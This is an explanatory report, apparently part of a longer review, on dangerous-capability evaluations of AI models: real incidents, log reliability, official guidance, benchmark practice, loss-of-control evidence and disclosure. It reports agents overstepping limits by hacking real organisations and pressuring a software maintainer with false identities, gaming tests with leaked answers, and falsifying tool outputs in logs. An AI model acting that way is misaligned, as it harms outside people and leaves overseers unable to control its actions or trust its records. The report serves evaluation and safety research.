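OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed, a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. These six runs made up three incidents, all in capture-the-flag tests involving Anthropic's evaluation partner Irregular.

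According to its prompt, the model was in a simulation and had no internet access, but the machines did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. In four of the six runs, the fictional target also shared its name with a real website's domain. The model had trouble reaching the simulated company, found the real one and broke into it.

Network access was a defining factor because Anthropic intended to test attacks on a closed network. The mistake could also have hidden a capability. The real company's systems did not contain the flag, so a run could have scored zero even though the model had broken into them.

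The false statement in the prompt was a separate factor and probably contributed to the models' behavior. Anthropic thinks the models might have behaved differently if the prompt had mentioned internet access, and that a clear list of permitted targets would probably have kept them off the internet. It has not reported an experiment testing either idea.

The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company and continued. Claude Mythos 5 suspected that its target was real but convinced itself otherwise. A newer internal model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Newer models may therefore be more careful, but each model faced a different scenario, which could equally explain the difference. Anthropic gives a similar warning.

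Anthropic describes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That conclusion favours Anthropic as the developer, and Opus 4.7's behaviour fits it least well. Still, the false prompt makes these runs poor evidence of propensity, because participants in a capture-the-flag exercise are supposed to attack everything within reach.

### Internet access by design

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in July, in which seven models attempted two cyber ranges. AISI deliberately allowed internet access because a human attacker would have it and because the agents needed to download tools. It also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to find out the most the models could do.

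Both settings were right for a claim about what attackers could achieve with an unfiltered model. But AISI had not anticipated that agents would use the internet to target real people and organisations. They did so in 10 of the 122 runs, taking 19 unsanctioned actions in total. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

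AISI had given the agents no explicit limits on what they could do online, because such limits had not seemed clearly necessary for models with alignment training. Some prompts also contained an error that led agents to believe they could solve the task only by going beyond its intended scope. The error probably contributed, but it can't be the whole explanation, since agents also took unsanctioned actions in some runs with correct instructions. Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that AISI's full technical report lists five possible contributing factors.

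A ban on deceiving people would be a defining factor in a test of the criminal-group claim. The group would have no reason to forbid its system from tricking a company's employees, so a test with the ban covers a narrower claim. Evaluators can't let a system deceive real people to get a more accurate score, but they could put simulated employees and a copy of a public code site inside the test network. Otherwise, they should impose the ban and report that the result excludes attacks that depend on deception. CSIS similarly argues that safe tests should not reproduce real conditions perfectly, and that evaluators should disclose what is missing.

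AISI has chosen tighter network controls. It will also require a justification for internet access in each evaluation and will check that agents can solve the tasks by the intended route.

### What final scores hid

Investigators reconstructed these incidents largely from logs, the step-by-step records of what agents did. Kirgis and colleagues read hundreds of agent logs and compared their findings with other evaluators' reports. They found hidden errors that had made some final scores too high and others too low.

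Some scores were too high because agents had found the answers to capture-the-flag puzzles in online blogs, or copied a solution from a later version of the code they were supposed to fix. Other scores were too low. A scoring bug led METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16% on one set of tasks, and an overly strict marking rule caused a 17% underestimate of Claude Opus 4.5 on another benchmark. In some tests, tool errors accounted for more than half of the failures.

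Scores can also hide harm. Customer-service agents, for example, charged or refunded customers more than twice the correct amount. A programming agent that makes a typo and one that deletes a whole branch of the code both get a zero, although only the second does damage.

Kirgis and colleagues then examined τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer. They counted a task as solved only if the agent succeeded in all five attempts. Errors and ambiguities in the tasks caused this measure to understate the performance of leading agents by nearly 50%. Requiring five successes magnifies the effect of small defects. If the simulated customer made a fatal mistake in one attempt out of ten, even a perfect agent would succeed in all five attempts only 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

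Evaluators assessing the claim about the criminal group should therefore read the logs of both successful and failed runs, because a model might succeed by using a leaked answer or fail because of a broken tool that the group would have replaced.

Logs aren't always reliable either. METR found falsified tool outputs in about 7% of the transcripts it examined from the Hugging Face incident. The falsifications it noticed were all small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI, however, reports that no attempt it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different records. Either way, evaluators should keep at least one copy of the log where the agents can't reach it.

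### What a single case can establish

One incident is enough to show that a factor can matter. After July 2026, no evaluator can reasonably assume that a test is isolated just because the plan calls for isolation. Kirgis and colleagues similarly argue that when evaluators search logs for rare, dangerous actions, a few confirmed examples may be enough evidence, so the search should above all avoid missing any.

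Case reports are much weaker evidence of how often something happens. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs by Mythos 5 (21%) and 1 of 35 by GPT-5.6 Sol (3%), but the runs were not independent because some agents found and reused accounts and files that an earlier agent had left online. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to a single line of activity by one agent. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 amount to about one in 23,500, but that figure pools different models and tasks and includes only what the reviewers found.

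Even if an evaluator saw no incidents in 122 independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as 2.4% per run at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, 1,000 runs would produce about 24 incidents.

Nor can the cases show how much each factor contributed, because several unusual conditions occurred together:

| Condition | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned internet access | No direct access | None | Open |
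| Actual internet access | Reached through the software store | Open | Open |
| Filters against misuse | Off | Off | Off |
| Obstacle to the intended solution | Some tasks apparently impossible | Simulated target hard to reach in two of the three incidents | Misleading prompts in some runs |
| Instructions about limits | Use only the specified flaw | No limits on where to look for the flag | No explicit limits on internet use |

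In all three evaluations, the filters were off, agents could reach the internet, and at least some agents could not see a way to do the task as intended. Any one of these conditions, or their combination, might have been decisive. To separate their effects, evaluators would have to change one condition at a time in a properly sealed copy of the test, for example by giving the same agents solvable and impossible versions of a task.

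After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks systems outside its assigned task. In preliminary experiments, the rate of such attacks fell more than 100-fold when the model ran with the agent software and system prompt used in OpenAI's products. The experiments changed the software and prompt together, so they don't show which one lowered the rate. They also measure propensity rather than ability, and a criminal group that could supply its own software and prompt would not have to use OpenAI's.

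## Surveys and official guidance on what evaluators include

In the July 2026 incidents, evaluators relied on assumptions they could have checked, for example about whether agents could reach the internet or each other. Official guidance might have reminded them to check, but it concentrates on elicitation, attackers' resources and safeguards. Published results often omit even basic evaluation settings.

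Four documents cover most of this topic. In the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) (2025), Appendix 3 of the safety and security chapter sets requirements for model evaluations. Developers can follow the code or show in another way that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission could enforce against them from August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) is a draft of voluntary guidelines from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

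The other two documents are less formal. Britain's AISI wrote its elicitation checklist to standardise experiments across its own teams, and the Frontier Model Forum describes common practice among its member companies without requiring anything.

### Matching the attacker

The *Code of Practice* requires developers' elicitation to be at least state of the art and to at least match what the relevant attackers could do. It lists what developers might adjust: computing budget, rate limits, agent software, tools, prompts and further training.

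For the criminal-group claim, matching three people with ordinary computing skills and $5,000 takes little effort, while state-of-the-art elicitation may need a team of specialists. Both standards are minimums, so the developer has to meet the more demanding one. This requirement suits a developer who wants to rule the capability out.

Draft guidance from the U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends that evaluators use prompts, agent software and further training to get the highest score possible. If an attacker could put in more effort than the evaluators did, the evaluators should allow for the difference when they interpret the score. For tests of safeguards, the draft suggests making up for the difference by giving testers extra access or an easier task. For example, if testers have three days and a criminal group has two weeks, the developer could tell the testers how its filters work so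 that they don't spend their time finding out. But nobody knows how much information makes up for the eleven missing days, and the draft gives no method for calculating it.

AISI distinguishes attackers by their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the subject, and their access to computing power. Subject knowledge matters because an attacker has to write good prompts and judge the answers. A biologist may be unable to build agent software, and a good programmer may not notice an error in a laboratory protocol. Evaluators should therefore specify these three factors separately instead of placing every attacker on one scale from novice to expert.

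The table compares the main requirements and recommendations, and its second column shows whether each factor is usually defining or only causal. Guidance on causal factors protects against a misleading score.

| Factor | Type | EU code | U.S. draft | AISI | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation effort | Causal | At least state of the art | Maximise the score | Try all promising prompting techniques; fix serious failures | Use the same techniques on all models compared |
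| Attacker's resources | Defining | Match them or exceed them | Compare them with the evaluators' and allow for any gap | Consider skill, knowledge and computing power | Build threat scenarios with experts |
| Tools and agent software | Defining if the claim names them, otherwise causal | Match expected use | Adjust the software; also test finished products | Check that the model uses its tools properly | Consider separate tests for new abilities, such as computer use |
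| Safeguards | Defining | Test the least protected version; attack the safeguards too | Consider testing with and without them, and inside a product | No rule in its public summary | Check whether refusals explain low scores |
| Leaked answers, bugs and other errors | Causal | Fix bugs and refusals; limit deliberate underperformance | Keep test data out of training data | Run a pilot study; avoid data leaks | Check for leaked answers and deliberate underperformance; repeat runs |

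The documents agree most closely on errors that make a model look weaker than it is. This makes sense for safety guidance, but leaked answers make a model look stronger than it is, which can lead a developer to restrict it unnecessarily.

### Context of use

The *Code of Practice* also requires an evaluation to match the expected context of use, including by using equivalent agent software and tools. That context covers products the developer is planning or considering. It also covers products built on similar models, if the developer knows of them and can't rule out a similar use of its own model.

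Suppose a developer plans to offer its model only through a simple programming interface, but customers already run a competitor's similar model in agent software that preserves the model's reasoning between steps. Under this second part, the developer would have to test its own model with equivalent software. On ARC-AGI-3, software of this kind raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 36 to 80 percentage points, so testing only with the simple interface could badly underestimate the capability customers would have.

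An evaluation can match every product and still miss how abilities combine. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, recommend testing interactions between capabilities. For example, a system might be only moderately persuasive and too weak at hacking to take over the criminal group's target from outside. But if it can talk an employee into giving it a password, its hacking skill may be enough. Separate tests of hacking and persuasion would give modest scores and miss this attack.

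The type of threshold also affects what evaluators have to include. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 technology companies committed to setting thresholds for intolerable risk. Raman and colleagues report that the companies could define these by capability, estimated risk, safeguards or deployment context. Evaluators need to test with safeguards off if the threshold is for the bare model's capability, but if it is for the risk that remains after release, they need to leave safeguards on and estimate how many people might attempt the harm. Two companies could therefore run different tests on similar models and both keep their commitments.

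### What the guidance leaves open

Appendix 3 doesn't specify how many attempts a system should get, what success rate counts as dangerous, or how to score cheating. It requires validity and reproducibility in general, so developers have to settle these points themselves. Developers who made different choices could all believe they had followed the code and still get very different results. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted cheating.

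The appendix also doesn't require evaluators to confirm that a test network is sealed or that agents can't communicate with each other. It does require enough staff and engineering support to inspect results for software bugs and refusals that might lower a score. Such an inspection might have uncovered the open internet connection in Anthropic's tests, but only if the reviewers had also looked for successful attacks on the wrong target.

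Newer guidance leaves some of the most relevant tests to other documents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until March 2026 on a draft about automated benchmarks. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes adversarial tests of safeguards and agent tests. It says that many of its practices also apply to agents, but that agent tests raise further questions about reliability, agent software and isolation. These factors caused the most trouble in July.

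In draft guidance, the U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends that a proxy task be at least as easy as causing the real harm, counting any difficulty that safeguards add, so that failure on the proxy is evidence of failure at the real task. The institute also accepts a single step of an attack as a test, because a model that does badly at one step will probably fail at the whole attack. This inference holds only if the attack requires that step.

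### When a developer can skip the full evaluation

The *Code of Practice* lets developers do less testing if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks are already acceptable. The new model must score no higher than the reference on simple benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error, and must have no known differences in tools, safeguards or other characteristics that could materially raise the risk. Developers can disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially raise the risk.

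A reference model must have gone through the full assessment or have been on the market before the EU published the chapter. A model that went through only part of the assessment apparently can't serve as the reference for the next one, which partly addresses the worry that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level in small, unnoticed steps.

The reliance on benchmarks is a weaker point. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a study of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 were highly saturated, meaning that the best models scored too close together for the benchmark to distinguish them well. If the reference model and the new model both score 97%, the new model may still be much more capable, because the benchmark has no harder questions that could reveal the difference.

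The Frontier Model Forum recommends choosing benchmarks that still distinguish between models and replacing those that don't. It adds that a model may gain a new kind of ability, such as interpreting images from a laboratory, without scoring higher on general benchmarks. Experts then have to judge whether the ability removes an obstacle for an attacker. The code's condition about known differences should cover this case if the developer recognises the difference as important.

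### What benchmark studies report

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles on benchmarks for language models. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, according to Ulurmak and Kurban. Leaving these out would matter in a dangerous-capability test. If a system takes over the test network in 10 of 40 attempts, its score of 25% is below the criminal-group threshold of 30%. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 14% to 40%, so the result doesn't show that the true rate is below the threshold.

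*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks intended to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Of these, 170 (81%) tested only known risks with predetermined triggers, such as a fixed list of jailbreaks. Another 33 searched for new forms of a known risk, and only two looked for risks nobody had anticipated. Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks (34%) stated which risks they covered.

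Most benchmarks in the two reviews are not dangerous-capability tests. Bean and colleagues reviewed language-model benchmarks in general, and many of those in the safety review measure bias, toxic language or refusals. The percentages therefore describe practice in related research and can't be used as error rates for tests of whether a model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

Yu and colleagues also object that 166 of the benchmarks (79%) rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates and don't measure how severe a failure is. This criticism applies less to the criminal-group claim, which is only about whether the group gains control of the network, because severity belongs in the later estimate of harm.

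They propose weighting refusal results by how often people make each kind of request:

estimated exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

For Claude 3 Haiku, the refusal rate was 97.8% for requests about self-harm and 84.8% for sexual content. In a collection of real conversations, these categories made up 0.05% and 5.93% of requests. The formula gives an exposure of about 0.001% for self-harm and 0.9% for sexual content, a difference of roughly 800 times between two categories with fairly similar refusal rates. (The paper prints 0.12% for sexual content, which doesn't follow from its own formula.)

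The weighting makes sense for common harms but could mislead a developer about rare, extreme ones. Hardly anyone asks a chatbot for help building a biological weapon, so the estimated exposure would be close to zero even if the model complied every time. But one capable attacker might cause a catastrophe. For dangerous capabilities, evaluators need to know how often the people who would try would succeed, however few they are.

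### The evidence on loss of control

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) examined a risk in which the system itself is the threat. They chose eight properties that could make a system hard to control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and the ability to copy itself, and assessed 19 studies of these properties.

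Three of the researchers separately rated each study on whether it measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether the result would hold outside the experiment. They settled disagreements by majority vote. A study rated "insufficient" on any of the three counted as speculative.

The evidence was "weakly plausible" for six of the eight properties. It was speculative for self-copying, where two studies had opposing results, and it leaned against situational awareness, a system's knowledge of itself and its circumstances. These labels describe the quality and direction of the evidence and are not probabilities. None of the 19 studies had strong evidence that its result would hold in real use.

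These judgements are sensitive to the scoring. Stricter ratings made situational awareness "highly implausible", and more generous ones could make it "weakly plausible". The review covers only models available up to mid-2025. Newer evidence suggests that one part of situational awareness is more plausible than the review judged. For example, internal signals in six open-weight models separated benchmark questions from real messages.

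Uuk and colleagues suspect that responsible researchers may never get strong real-world evidence for the most dangerous properties. To observe under fully realistic conditions whether a system would copy itself across the internet, researchers would have to let it try. The incidents of July 2026 involved real companies and people, but nobody could responsibly repeat them as an experiment. A regulator that demanded equally realistic evidence for every risk would therefore tend to neglect the risks that are too dangerous to test that way. Uuk and colleagues recommend adjusting the standard of evidence to the type of risk.

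### What developers disclose

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares disclosures by eight developers with the EU code's elicitation requirements. It notes that, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported flexible token limits in cyber tests and, for some tests related to weapons of mass destruction, the success rate within five attempts. Readers need both details, because a model could miss a 30% threshold on a single attempt but exceed it within five.

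Outside tests of GPT-6.2 Astra offer examples of fuller disclosure. Public accounts of AISI's Zero Energy test cover the model's tools, starting position and token use, as well as the number of runs, the safeguards and the definition of success. They also disclose a configuration error that favoured the models. SecureBio reported which safeguards were active in each variant it tested.

Benchmark results rarely include such detail. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) analysed about 102,000 reported results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. When developers and outside parties had both reported on the same test, the outside parties gave 16.6% of these settings and the developers gave none.

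Some of the gaps may exist because the database missed settings described deep inside long system cards. But readers can seldom make up for missing settings by comparing sources, because 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold about half the time.

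### A common reporting format

Reuel and colleagues propose Evaluation Cards to make evaluation results easier to interpret. They reviewed 52 papers and interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists to decide what a card should contain. Software fills in much of each card from existing databases, and a card can be useful even if some fields are empty.

Each card identifies the exact test behind a score. For example, if a report says GPT-5 scored 99.4% "on MATH", the card shows that the score is for the advanced questions in a particular version of that benchmark. Cards also show which settings are missing, whether the developer or someone else reported the score, and which results aren't comparable because the setups differed.

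The reproducibility check relies mainly on five settings for the model and its instructions: the prompt template, the token limit, the reasoning setting and two settings that control how randomly the model picks words. A cyber test could pass this check even if the evaluators didn't report whether safeguards were on, whether a human helped or how they scored cheating. The wider framework can also record the context of a test, leaked answers and test awareness, but software can collect this information only if evaluators publish it.

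A card for a dangerous-capability test would be more useful if it began with the capability claim, because readers could then see which settings the claim fixes and check whether the test matched them. Ulurmak and Kurban followed a similar rule in their survey. They recorded an attack's success rate with the target model, the judge, the attacker's access and the number of attempts, and did not treat a high rate as stronger evidence when the number of attempts or the judge was unclear.

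### How much to publish

Full disclosure lets other researchers repeat a test, find its errors and compare models fairly. It also makes a developer's decision easier to challenge. When a company clears a model after a test with a small computing budget, outsiders can object only if they know the budget.

Publishing details of an evaluation could help an attacker, because a working prompt or a transcript of a successful attack may amount to instructions. The U.S. AI Safety Institute therefore recommends publishing as much about evaluations as possible without endangering the public, and as much about safeguards as possible without making them ineffective. Developers can restrict the most sensitive material to national security authorities.

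Published test questions can also end up in the training data of later models, which may then score well from memory. Developers can reduce this by publishing a few sample tasks and keeping the rest private. The samples show outsiders what the test was like, although a developer could choose flattering ones unless it picks them at random.

Another objection is the amount of work documentation takes. Reuel and colleagues point out that forms and checklists often repeat work developers have already done for their system cards, and that evaluators have not widely adopted this kind of documentation. Automatic collection makes forms easier to fill in, but evaluators still have to read hundreds of transcripts to find out why runs failed.

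None of these objections justifies leaving out the basic conditions of a test. The number of attempts, the time limit, the amount of human help and the status of the safeguards take a few lines to report and usually reveal little about how to carry out an attack. Agent software is harder to report safely, because the criminal group would know which program to download if the developer named the one that worked best. A developer could publish the number of programs it tried and the range of scores, and give the programs' names only to outside evaluators.

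The *Code of Practice* already provides for such access. Independent experts must also test a model unless it qualifies as similarly safe or the developer can't find qualified evaluators. They should receive enough time and adequate information, including the system prompt and earlier test results where appropriate. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.
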